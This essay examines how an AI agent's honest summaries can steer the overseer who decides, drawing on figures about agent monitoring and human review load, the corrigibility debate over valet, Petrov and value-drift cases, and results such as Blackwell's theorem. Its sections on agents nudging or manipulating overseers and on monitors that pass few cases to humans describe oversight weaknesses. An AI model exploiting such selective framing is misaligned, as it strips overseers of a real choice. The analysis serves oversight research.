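# How honest summaries of complex decisions steer the people who must decide

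## Agents, overseers and the summaries between them

An AI agent is a software system, usually running on a large language model, that carries out tasks with many steps. It reads files, runs programs, sends messages, and chooses its next step based on what it finds. The people who run agents generally keep some decisions for themselves. When the agent reaches one of these decisions, it stops, describes the situation to a person with the authority to decide, and acts on the answer. This practice is *deference*, and the person is the *overseer*.

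The overseer rarely sees the situation firsthand. She relies on a *summary*, a shortened account that must leave out some true and relevant considerations, and the agent chooses which ones. This report considers an agent that tells no lies and wants no particular outcome, but whose choice of what to mention may still settle the answer before the overseer starts to think.

### Why an agent would ask

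The usual argument for deference starts from the agent's ignorance of what people want. If someone tells an agent to clear out the old customer records, the agent has to guess which records they mean. It may usually guess right, but designers who expect occasional errors will want it to check first when a mistake would be serious. A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile.

Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to the overseer wanting some action. The action is worth *g* if she wants it and does damage *l* if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth zero, and asking her takes time and trouble equivalent to a loss of *c*. Acting at once then has an expected value of *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. If the overseer answers correctly, asking has an expected value of *pg* − *c*, because the agent acts only when she wants it to. Asking is therefore better whenever (1 − *p*)*l* is greater than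 *c*. If *l* is 100 and *c* is 2, an agent that is 95 per cent sure should ask, because the expected damage from acting at once is 5. At 99 per cent, the expected damage falls to 1, and the agent should act without asking. Theorists have proposed more cautious designs, such as a pessimistic agent that turns to a human mentor when the worst case it still considers plausible is bad enough.

All of this assumes that the overseer's answer adds information the agent did not have. If her yes only reflects how the agent framed the question, the agent acts exactly when it would have acted anyway. The value of asking then falls to *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* − *c*, which is the expected value of acting on the agent's own guess, minus *c* for asking the question.

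People may also want an agent to defer for a reason other than its ignorance. A patient can want to make the decision about her own operation even if the surgeon would choose as well as she would. But here too, deferring to her gives her what she wants only if she actually makes the decision.

### More work than anyone can read

An overseer can sometimes skip the summary and read everything behind a single decision. Judging by the figures, she is unlikely to manage this for all the work that agents now produce.

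*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company monitors its own agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's figures. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Software therefore selects which cases people see before any decision about how to describe them.

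The same company's staff cannot keep up with the agents that work for them directly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, calculated that even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Agents that employees ran interactively ran for six hours for every employee hour in August. This ratio does not compare equal amounts of work because, as Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for people and added up the running time of all agents and their sub-agents. A perhaps more telling figure from the same article is that agents spent about 80 per cent of the time in interactive sessions waiting for new instructions. Employees have responded by building tools to show them what the agents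 are doing, and such tools have to shorten what they show.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a more typical employer than an AI laboratory, a mid-sized software company whose technical chief told his engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before they go in. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company's labels attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

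The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow careful study or a glance at the title, and the two look the same in the records. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or how hard the code will be to maintain.

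Open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the reviewing, show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most AI-assisted pull requests were closed without explicit review. When people do review code closely, AI-generated code takes them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

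None of these studies measured how much reviewers relied on summaries. But a reviewer who must approve or reject work she has no time to read has to rely on the title, the description, or the agent's closing report. This situation is older than software. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was in the summary writer's position when he had minutes to report a missile alarm to his superiors. The situation now arises more often, and a machine writes the report.

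### Steering without manipulation

From here on, *steering* means any effect that the choice of summary has on the decision, intended or not. A summary is *honest* if every sentence in it is true and its writer is not trying to make the reader believe anything false. Even a text message can be an honest summary that steers a decision.

A woman looking for a flat is stuck at work, and the landlord wants an answer by noon, so her brother views the place for her. He notices a dozen things about it but only has time to type two lines. He might write that the flat is bright, quiet and ten minutes from her office, with a rent at the top of her budget. Or he might write that it is on the fourth floor without a lift and needs a new kitchen, with a rent at the top of her budget. Both messages are true, but she would take the flat after reading the first and turn it down after reading the second. Her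 brother steers her decision even though he doesn't mind what she chooses and just writes down whatever struck him.

Even if he gives her both sides, her decision can depend on which good and bad points he picks. Suppose he writes that the flat is bright but on the fourth floor without a lift. This looks fairer than giving one side, but it leaves out the ten-minute walk to the office, which for her might have outweighed everything else. If he had mentioned the walk instead of the brightness, she might have decided the other way.

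Has the brother manipulated his sister? On the current definition he has not. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, start with persuasion, which they take to be any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion is the benign part of it: the persuader is open about the goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the other person free to weigh them. *Manipulation* is the harmful part. It deliberately gets around or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or by misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is a special case of it. The paper sets manipulation apart from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which rearranges how the options appear. (It also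 uses "steering", but for something else, namely instructing a model to manipulate.)

The important word in the definition is "deliberately". Whether someone is manipulating another person depends on how they influence that person, and the brother does so innocently. Suppose instead that he secretly wants his sister to live near him and sends the first message because he expects it to work. That would very probably count as manipulation, since he hides his goal and picks the facts to get past her judgement. His sister would still read the same two lines and make the same decision. A check for manipulation could at best distinguish the two cases. It would not detect the steering, which is equally strong in both.

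In experiments with 10,101 participants, DeepMind researchers measured how far a model with a hidden goal could move people's beliefs and choices on public policy, money and health. A comparison group had no contact with the model and instead turned over information cards, which the researchers had picked to make one option look better than the other. This slanted selection of facts was a sensible baseline for measuring the model's influence, but for an overseer who reads summaries all day, that kind of selection is the problem.

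### Three kinds of neutrality

If a writer can steer readers without meaning to, it is natural to ask for a neutral writer, but "neutral" has several meanings. The American political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three of them when writing about the state, which on the liberal view should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. His distinction applies to summaries with little change.

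*Neutrality of procedure* means that the summary follows a rule that somebody fixed without regard to which outcome it would favour. For example, the sister could have told her brother beforehand to report price, distance and noise, in that order, for every flat he saw. *Neutrality of aim* means that the writer does not choose the summary to favour an outcome; the first brother has it and the scheming one lacks it. *Neutrality of effect* means that the summary makes no outcome more likely than it would otherwise be. A summary can easily be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. The rule about price, distance and noise is neutral in procedure, but it favours cheap, central, quiet flats with no lift, because the brother would not report that the lift is missing.

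Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect. As Dai and Xiao (2025) recount in *Embracing Contradiction*, he argued that institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ways of life gain or lose followers, whatever their designers intended, and that trying to cancel this influence is futile. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar conclusion about neutrality between the ideals that people will come to adopt, though he added that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

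Without further argument, less of this applies to a two-line message than it might seem, because a school influences a child for years while a summary bears on one decision. If the flat has damp walls, a leaking roof and a rent the sister cannot pay, any honest message of reasonable length will lead her to refuse, so the choice between messages makes no difference. Neutrality of effect is therefore possible in easy cases. It is in doubt in hard cases, where considerations conflict and there is no room for them all. Raz's remark matters there too, because one way of summarising might steer much less than another even if every way steers to some degree.

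The phrase "than it would otherwise be" is also ambiguous, because a summary can be compared with other summaries of the same length or with the full source. Steering, in the sense above, is a difference between summaries of the same length. A *decision flip* occurs when a summary leads the reader to a different decision from the one the full source supports. A flip is the more serious failure, and to detect one, somebody has to work out what the full source supports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

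The difficulty would disappear if every decision had a *canonical summary*, one that is right at its length for every reader, whatever that reader values. The agent would then have nothing left to choose. Its designers could tell it to write the canonical summary, and anyone could check whether it had. The example of the flat makes this look doubtful. A reader with a bad knee needs to hear about the stairs, and one who works from home has no use for the distance to the office. A good summary seems to depend on the *reader's weights*, meaning how much each consideration counts for the person deciding. Perhaps one summary could still serve both readers. The first question to settle is whether canonical summaries exist, and for which kinds of decision, along with which of Rawls's three neutralities a summary can reach.

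If many hard decisions have no canonical summary, the agent has to pick one of several honest accounts, and its pick partly determines the overseer's reply. The overseer still says yes or no, and the agent still obeys. The second question is whether deference then still serves its purpose, or whether the agent has gone to the effort of asking only to have its own choice repeated.

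## The argument that every honest summary steers

The doubt about canonical summaries rests on an argument with four premises.

1. A summary of a complex decision has to leave out some true considerations.
2. Some of the considerations it leaves out would count for something with the reader.
3. An honest writer could have made more than one selection.
4. At least two of those honest selections would lead the reader to different decisions.
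5. So whoever makes the selection partly makes the decision.

The first three premises are hard to deny for any decision that needs summarising. A writer with room for three points out of a dozen will nearly always cut something the reader would have cared about, and several different sets of three would usually be honest. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is the one that fails in easy cases, such as the damp flat that the sister would refuse whichever honest message her brother sent.

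The conclusion includes the word "partly" because the reader still decides how much weight to give each consideration the writer selects. Where the fourth premise holds, the conclusion applies to good summaries as well as bad ones. Even a summary that leads the reader to the decision the full source supports has steered her, because another honest summary would have led her to a different one.

### Two flood-defence plans

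A constructed example shows how little it takes for the fourth premise to hold. A town must choose between two flood-defence plans, A and B. An agent has compared them on six considerations and scored the difference on each in points, with positive scores favouring A and negative scores favouring B.

| Consideration | Points for plan A |
|---|---|
| Cost | +4 |
| Building time | +3 |
| Wildlife | +1 |
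| Upkeep | −2 |
| Protection in the worst floods | −3 |
| Homes lost | −4 |

The total is −1, so B wins narrowly. Suppose the overseer has time for only three of the six considerations and adds them up as if there were no others. There are 20 ways to pick the three, and each gives a true summary. Of these, 9 lead her to choose A and 10 lead her to choose B. The remaining one (building time, wildlife and homes lost) comes to zero.

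A longer summary helps less than one might expect. If the agent shows five of the six considerations, she still chooses A in three of the six possible cases, because omitting any one of the points against A tips the total in A's favor.

A summary can still steer the overseer when it follows a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the rule is "Show the three largest." Cost and homes lost come first with 4 points each, and they cancel out. Building time and protection tie for third place at 3 points each, so whichever the agent includes decides the result. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, it includes building time and A wins, although alphabetical order has nothing to do with floods. "Show the two strongest points on each side" gives a total of exactly 0, so the overseer sees a tie even though the full list isn't tied.

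Both rules also depend on how the agent divided up the considerations. It could reasonably have treated upkeep as part of the cost and scored "lifetime cost" at +2. The plans are the same and the total is still −1. But the three largest items are now homes lost, building time and protection, which come to −4, and B wins without any tie. The two strongest points on each side now come to −2, so that rule also leads to B.

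The total, "B is better by one point", is shorter than any of these summaries and agrees with the full list, but it already contains the agent's weights. An overseer who counts wildlife three times gets +1 from the full list and prefers A, so for her the report that B is better is wrong. None of the 20 three-item summaries leads her to A and the original overseer to B, as the full list would.

One objection is that steering is strongest where it does the least harm. In the example, B wins by one point, so an overseer who ends up with A loses only one point. The objection has some merit. If plan A scored −10 on homes instead of −4, B would win by 7 points, and showing the three largest items would lead to B however the agent broke the tie. Seven of the 20 honest summaries would still lead to A, but they all leave out the homes, which a sensible agent would not do.

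The reply is that even a sensible agent must use someone's weights to decide which considerations are large. An agent that gives wildlife one point has little reason to mention it. If the overseer would have given it ten, A beats B by 8 points on the full list, but a summary of only cost, homes and flood protection leads her to choose B without learning that wildlife was at stake. The loss is small only if the agent's weights are close to hers.

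The fourth premise fails for some versions of the example. If A won on cost by 4 points and lost on everything else by at least 3, any summary that mentioned cost would also mention two items that together outweighed it. All 20 summaries would then lead to B. So a decision can be easy in this sense even when the considerations conflict, as long as no small selection of them reverses the balance.

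### A valet and a will

The flood example keeps the overseer's weights fixed and changes only what she hears. Researchers on AI safety have mostly argued about a harder situation, in which the agent's words can also change what the person cares about. Their debate centres on *corrigibility*. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe this as following a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". They formally define one variant, for shutdown instructions, and prove that it preserves the human's autonomy. For summaries, the difficulty is deciding which influence is inappropriate.

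In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is writing his will. The billionaire asks for the family photograph albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews, but he won't have time to look through every album. The valet could tilt the will for or against one grandnephew by putting a few good or bad pictures of him on top. Armstrong thinks a better valet would pick a representative cross-section. Better still, the valet would ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and pick photographs relevant to them.

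Even a representative cross-section leaves the valet something to decide. He could pick the same number of photographs for each nephew, or pick in proportion to how often each appears in the albums. The second method favours the nephew who visited most.

Asking the billionaire for his criteria works if he knows what they are, but Armstrong also considers cases where he doesn't. Suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, but is badly wrong about what he was like then. The valet then has to decide which version of his employer to serve.

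In the most difficult variation, the billionaire wants to give his money to charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could emphasize administrative costs, health, animals or people close to home. Each emphasis would fit the billionaire's vague ideas but leave him with somewhat different values.

Armstrong concluded that a list of forbidden techniques could never be complete. An AI that could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation would not need threats or tricks. One would instead have to compare where the person ended up with where he ought to have ended up, which requires knowing his true values. But if the AI knew those, it could simply act on them, and deferring to him would add little. Armstrong allowed that partial knowledge, such as a range of acceptable outcomes, might be enough.

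Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied to Armstrong that whether such steering is acceptable depends on the adviser's motive. It is wrong for an adviser to direct the billionaire towards administrative costs because they make charities easier for the adviser to compare, but fine to do so because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal. Ideally, Shah added, the adviser would describe the ways the billionaire might be convinced and ask which he endorses.

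As with the brother and the flat, a good motive does not weaken the steering. Shah's further suggestion would weaken it if the adviser could describe the options without steering that choice too, but the description would itself be a summary and fairly hard to write.

Paul Christiano, whose own plan for safe AI relied on corrigibility, proposed that users test an agent by asking what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admits that it wants them to believe something in particular, they can tell it to stop. If it answers dishonestly, they can keep asking related questions and will probably notice an inconsistency, unless it has constructed an elaborate set of lies. Armstrong replied that true answers can mislead too. The valet could truthfully say that he is doing his best to help his employer write his will.

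Christiano's test may well be useful against an agent with a hidden aim. The agent in the flood example would rightly pass it, because it has no aim beyond informing the overseer. But its choice between building time and protection would still decide which plan the town builds.

### Petrov and the two texts

Unlike that agent, which someone might excuse for not knowing what the overseer will do after reading, the AI adviser in Armstrong's other case from 2018 can predict its reader's decision. Petrov, the Soviet officer with the missile alarm, finds the attack pattern unlikely and has decided not to report it. When the adviser asks whether he needs any advice, he requests documentation on how detection computers malfunction. In the few minutes available, the adviser can start him on introductory text A or B. It can predict that after A he will warn his superiors, perhaps setting off a nuclear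 war, and that after B he will not.

Refusing to answer would still steer Petrov, because the conversation has already disrupted his thinking. If the agent refuses now, he will issue a warning that he would not have issued if the agent had never spoken. So by the time he asks his question, none of the agent's options is neutral. One participant in the discussion suggested telling Petrov that the available texts are inconclusive, but this is also information, and a cautious officer might take it as a reason to suspect a glitch.

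Christiano replied that the agent should go by Petrov's preferences about texts. Petrov wants a text that makes true claims, gets to the point quickly, and engages his sympathies only in ways he would endorse. He does not prefer a text because of the decision it will lead him to. If he already knew which decision he wanted, he would have no reason to read. So the agent should choose a text for the features he cares about, and never by reasoning backwards from what he will do after reading it.

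Armstrong did not think this settled the choice. Petrov might have two half-formed loyalties, to human survival and to his superiors, and the agent's text would push him towards one or the other. His preferences about how to deliberate are no more likely to be consistent than his other preferences, and probably less so. Where they conflict or don't cover the case, something else has to determine which text he gets, perhaps chance or some pressure hidden in the designers' definition of a good text. Armstrong therefore wanted the agent to consider the outcome as well.

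Christiano answered that people often think about a problem without knowing the answer in advance, yet their conclusions are not random. Working hard on a question pushes a person strongly towards the right answer, even though nobody has picked that answer and worked backwards from it.

Christiano seems right that an agent that follows his rule has neutrality of aim and is not choosing Petrov's decision for him in the way a manipulator would. Whether a decision that the agent foresaw still belongs to Petrov is a separate question. The rule also gives the agent something definite to do, unlike the instruction to "have no effect". Armstrong is right that the rule is incomplete. In the flood example, all 20 summaries are true and equally short, so the agent can't use truth or length to choose between them. It can use relevance, but only if it knows the overseer's weights.

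Their remaining disagreement is partly about how often a reader's preferences about texts favor a single text, which is an empirical question. If Petrov would clearly prefer text B for its accuracy and brevity, the agent should send B, and the agent's foresight adds nothing troubling. If he would be equally happy with either text, how the agent breaks the tie determines whether he raises the alarm. Neither man offered evidence on how common such ties are.

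### When small errors add up

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate over *The limits of corrigibility*, worried about an agent that honestly tries to do as Christiano asks and gets it slightly wrong. The agent tells its user that he should perhaps value something he does not value now, and offers to explain the main arguments on both sides. It is completely honest, but it gives a little too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, get an honest answer to each, and still end up convinced of something false. Wei Dai noted that the same could happen with factual beliefs or choices of strategy.

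Normally one would hope that the user notices and corrects the agent. Christiano had described corrigibility as a basin of attraction, meaning that a roughly corrigible agent would help its user make it more corrigible. Wei Dai pointed out that after the conversation, the agent has already convinced the user who is supposed to correct it, and nothing pulls him back to his original view. Christiano accepted that the agent must answer to the user as he is now, and that the user's values can change. He wanted the agent to influence those values only in the way the user wants, and said he was not promising an AI that would rule out moral error.

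Wei Dai answered that even small errors about what the user wants "could snowball" into large changes in the user's values. And when the user has only a vague idea of how he wants his values to develop, the agent's own tendencies will largely determine how they do.

How much this steering matters depends on whether its effects cancel out across summaries. Suppose an overseer reads 100 summaries, and each shifts her outlook by one unit. If the shifts go in independent random directions, she will typically end up about 10 units from where she began, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of shifts. If they all go the same way, she ends up 100 units away. Armstrong hoped for something like the random case when he wrote that his own partial remedies could at best turn the AI's manipulation into a random walk. But if one agent writes all the summaries, it is likely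 to choose what to include in the same way each time. Wei Dai's snowball would be worse than either case, because each shift also changes how the overseer judges the next summary.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano agreed that these problems exist, that corrigibility alone does not solve them, and that they were worth listing separately, though he gave them a lower priority than Wei Dai did. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had altered people's values, in ways they never endorsed, more than AI will. He made clear that this was a guess by calling it a random example. The exchange does establish that an agent's honesty and good intentions do not limit how far its readers' values drift.

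### Counsel, manipulation and indifference

Participants in the debate so far have assumed that people could tell good influence from bad if they looked closely enough. Steven Byrnes (2026) doubts this in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He works on the safety of future brain-like AI and declines to comment on language models, but his doubts are about the human concepts of good and bad influence.

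He argues that people feel manipulated when they trace their action back to someone else's will instead of their own. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, we treat the pressing as Bob's doing. We are assuming that a person's will has no causes of its own. But everyone's wants have causes, including what they have read, and the assumption makes less sense the better an agent can predict the person. Whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" also tends to depend on whether we like it.

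If nobody can define the line, a designer might penalise influence on both sides of it. Max Harms, another safety researcher, proposed this in 2024 as a stopgap, though he said he disliked it. His formula compares what the person would probably value if the agent carried out its plan with what she would probably value if it did nothing, and rates the similarity from 0 to 1. The agent multiplies that rating by a measure of how much the plan increases her power to get what she wants. A plan that increases her power by 10 with a similarity of 0.5 therefore scores 5, the same as a plan that increases it by 5 and leaves her values unchanged.

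Harms saw that the formula would discourage an agent even from discussing the history of philosophy. It would also stop the agent from protecting people against manipulation by others, since its help would leave them with different values than they would otherwise have had. He later told readers to discard the whole formalism because a separate mistake in its measure of power could have rewarded an agent for ruining the world.

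Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms answered that the penalty applies only to changes in what people value for its own sake. The agent may tell someone that the shop is closed, even though this changes her plan to go there, but it may not change how much she cares about pigs by telling her harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated his point.

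Harms's distinction is sensible, but it barely affects ordinary summaries. In the flood example, the overseer's weights never change, so all 20 summaries have a similarity of 1. The penalty is therefore the same for the 9 that lead to plan A and the 10 that lead to plan B.

Another possible solution is an agent that gives people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting. Byrnes finds this idea attractive but rejects it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover surprising truths and explain them to people, and he doubts that anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and tries different approaches until the confusion clears. The teacher is working towards a particular state of the pupil's mind, and because beliefs and wants affect each other,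 this also affects what the pupil wants.

This objection is strong against an agent that doesn't care about its reader's mind at all, but weaker against one that is indifferent only between the options. The flood agent can care a great deal whether the overseer knows how many homes each plan would destroy, and explain it repeatedly if necessary, without minding which plan she chooses. Readers of Byrnes's essay suggested similar compromises. One was that the agent should aim for people to understand its evidence and arguments fully, but should not try to get around whatever bias leads them to reject the conclusion. Another was that it should help with the question someone has asked and ignore what their new beliefs might lead to later.

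But better understanding is an awkward target for a short summary, because understanding can improve while the decision gets worse. A participant in another of Armstrong's discussions gave a numerical example. Someone expects one option to yield 1 and another to yield 2, when they really yield 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but ranks them correctly, so she picks the second. Then an adviser shows her plenty of accurate evidence about the second option alone. Her estimate of it falls to about 2/3, its true value, and she switches to the first option, which she still expects to yield 1. To prevent this, the adviser would have to correct her about both options, and a summary may have room for only one.

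## When one short summary can serve readers with different aims

Mathematicians can calculate how long a summary needs to be and whether one summary of that length could serve several readers. In their models, the world is in one of several possible situations. Only the agent knows which one, and it sends the overseer a message that depends on the situation. If it sends the same message in two situations, it has *merged* them, and the overseer cannot tell them apart. Length is measured in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a message of *m* bits can distinguish 2^*m* situations.

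### One reader with known payoffs

When an agent knows what each action would be worth to a single overseer in each situation, it can shorten its summary without making her choice worse. Walsh (2026), in *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, describes the shortest such summary. The agent may merge two situations exactly when the same action is best in both. She can then always take that action, whereas if the agent merged situations that call for different actions, she would do the same thing in both and be wrong in one. Walsh presents this as a familiar idea from decision theory and applies it to how a brain or an AI system should compress its own evidence before acting.

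In his example, a system is 90 per cent confident of something, but the source of its information may be sound or shaky. Acting is worth 0.50 if the source is sound and −0.10 if it is shaky, while checking first is worth 0.35 either way. The best choice is therefore to act on a sound source and check a shaky one, but a reader given only the confidence can't tell which she has. If the two are equally likely, acting is worth 0.20 on average, so she always checks and loses 0.15 whenever the source was sound. One extra bit indicating whether the source is sound removes the loss. If mistakes did less harm, so that acting on a shaky source was worth 0.40, she would act in both cases and wouldn't need the extra bit. The shortest lossless summary of the same situations therefore depends on the payoffs.

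The agent can merge all cases that share a best action, so the summary only has to name that action. For a choice between two plans, this takes one bit, such as "choose B". Over many decisions the average can be lower, because a code can give the most common answer the shortest message. The limit is the *entropy* of the best action, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is how often each action is best. If plan A is right in 90 per cent of cases, the entropy is about 0.47 bits per decision.

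Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, extend this to a changing world where an observer sends messages to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can always act optimally only if the observer sends enough bits to keep up with changes in the best action; other changes don't matter. In one of their simulations, the returns from two options fluctuated constantly over 1,000 periods, but the better option changed only five times, so the observer could nearly always have sent "same as before".

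When the agent knows an overseer's payoffs, the best short summary for her is a recommendation, which leaves her nothing to decide. If the agent does not know her payoffs, watching her for longer may not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), which studies AI models that draw on a person's own records, considers two sets of values that would have produced the same records but call for different actions now. Any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time under one of them, however long the records are. For example, an agent that has only seen an overseer approve road repairs cannot work out how much she values wildlife, so she would have to tell it.

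### Several readers and the sufficient statistic

When a summary has to serve several readers without loss, the agent can give two situations the same summary only if no reader would act differently in them. The agent can meet this condition by listing one recommendation for each reader. If each reader chooses between two options, *k* readers need at most *k* bits.

That doesn't help if there are too many readers to list or the agent doesn't know who they are. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* states that if *N* groups of situations remain after all the permitted merging, an exact summary needs log₂ *N* bits, rounded up. Suppose the source consists of *n* independent yes-or-no facts and a reader might need any of them. Then the agent can't merge any situations, *N* is 2^*n*, and the shortest exact summary needs *n* bits, which makes it as long as the list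 of facts. With 20 such facts, there are about a million situations and the summary needs 20 bits.

When the source is repetitive, a summary can be much shorter. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of the data that keeps all the information they contain about some unknown quantity. Formally, *T* is sufficient for the unknown *θ* if the probability of the full data given *T* does not depend on *θ*.

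Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 1,000 times to find out how often it lands heads. The full record takes 1,000 bits, but the number of heads takes only 10, because it has only 1,001 possible values. The number is sufficient because, if there were 600 heads, every order of 600 heads and 400 tails is equally likely, however bent the coin is. A reader who knows only the number could shuffle 600 heads and 400 tails and get a sequence that is as useful to her as the real one, whatever she wanted the record for.

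This argument does not depend on the reader's payoffs, so the number of heads serves every reader who wants to know about the bend in the coin, whether she is a gambler or the manufacturer. A probability can also serve readers who all care about the same uncertain event. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) credits the American mathematician with showing in 1947 that it is rational to summarise data in this way.

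A sufficient statistic serves every reader whose payoffs depend on the same unknown quantity, but the number of heads does not serve someone who bet on the third toss. In the flood-defence example, cost and wildlife matter separately and knowing one reveals little about the other, so the sufficient statistic is the whole list.

Images are a practical case between these extremes. People who sort photographs by subject mostly don't mind if a photograph is slightly brighter or cropped. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) prove in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* that when a whole set of tasks ignores the same differences, one summary can serve all of them without loss. It only has to record which group of interchangeable images a photograph belongs to. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their compressor used less than a thousandth of the storage that JPEG needs,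 and software classified the images as well as before. But the compressor might have discarded the original brightness, which someone might later want to know.

### Blackwell's theorem

Often a summary is too short to include a sufficient statistic, and the agent has to choose between summaries that each lose information. Blackwell worked out when one of them is better for everybody. He compared statistical experiments in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). His theorem also applies to reports. Report P is at least as good as report Q for all decision-makers, whatever their payoffs, exactly when someone could produce Q by adding noise to P.

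Adding noise means replacing each message in P with another message, possibly at random, without looking at the situation again. Blurring a number and deleting a paragraph both count. If noise turns P into Q, a reader who has P can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with Q, so she can't be worse off with P. This is one half of the theorem, and the reasoning is the same as for the shuffled coin tosses. The other half is harder to prove. If no noise turns P into Q, a reader of Q can act in some way that a reader of P cannot imitate, and some payoffs reward acting that way.

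The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the theorem with a signal that is right three times out of four. Anyone with two independent readings can ignore the second, so two readings are at least as good as one for everyone. Yet someone who only has to guess which of two equally likely states is true gains nothing from the second reading. If the readings disagree, she is back to an even guess, and overall she is right 75 per cent of the time with one reading or two. Someone who acts only when she is at least 80 per cent sure does gain, because two readings that agree make her 90 per cent sure.

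The full source is therefore also at least as good as any summary of it, since summarising adds noise. *Argus* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents on long tasks, applies this to the records agents keep. The record of how an agent reached a result is at least as useful as the result alone. It is more useful for some later decision if two records could have ended in the same result but call for different next steps.

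But the theorem assumes a reader who takes in everything and draws every correct inference. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a compressed message can keep all the relevant information and still leave a reader of limited ability doing barely better than guessing, even though she would have understood the original perfectly. So the theorem doesn't show that an overseer with ten minutes should prefer 300 pages to a good summary.

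The theorem's other limit, which matters more here, is that it cannot rank many pairs of reports, because neither is a noisy version of the other. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) gives a simple test for such pairs. If one reader strictly prefers report P and another strictly prefers report Q, then adding noise to either report cannot produce the other.

### Two facts and one bit

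For example, a canteen might label its dishes for two diners, one allergic to nuts and the other to milk. Each dish has a 50% chance of containing nuts and, independently, a 50% chance of containing milk. Each diner wants to eat exactly the dishes that are safe for her. The label has room for one bit, so the canteen can either mark a dish or leave it unmarked. The diners know what the mark means.

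If the mark means "contains nuts", the nut-allergic diner is right every time, while the milk-allergic diner learns nothing and is right half the time. If the mark means "contains both", a quarter of the dishes have it, and both diners correctly refuse those. An unmarked dish is equally likely to contain neither, only nuts or only milk, so each diner does best to guess that it is safe for her, which is right two times out of three. Overall, each diner is right in 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75 per cent of cases.

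| What the mark means | Nut-allergic diner right | Milk-allergic diner right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains nuts | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Contains milk | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Contains both | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Contains at least one | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All four labels are honest, equally short and equally accurate on average, so readers cannot choose between them on accuracy. The nut-allergic diner prefers the nut label to the "both" label, and the milk-allergic diner prefers the "both" label. So by Blackwell's theorem, neither of these two labels is a noisy version of the other.

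Two labels treat the diners equally, which might seem fairer, but they cause different mistakes. With "contains both", every mistake is a diner eating something she is allergic to, while "contains at least one" can only lead her to refuse a dish that was safe.

Nobody with an allergy would count those mistakes as equal. Suppose eating a harmful dish is a loss of 10 and refusing a safe one is a loss of 1. Under the "both" label, an unmarked dish still has a one-in-three chance of harming either diner, so she refuses it. She therefore refuses every dish, as she would without a label, and loses 0.5 per dish on average. Under the "at least one" label, she can safely eat the unmarked dishes, and her average loss falls to 0.25. Under the nut label, the nut-allergic diner loses nothing and the milk-allergic diner loses 0.5, which also averages 0.25. Weighting the mistakes more realistically rules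 out the "both" label, but the canteen still has to decide whether to help one diner completely or both of them partly.

### Where the reader's aims enter the formula

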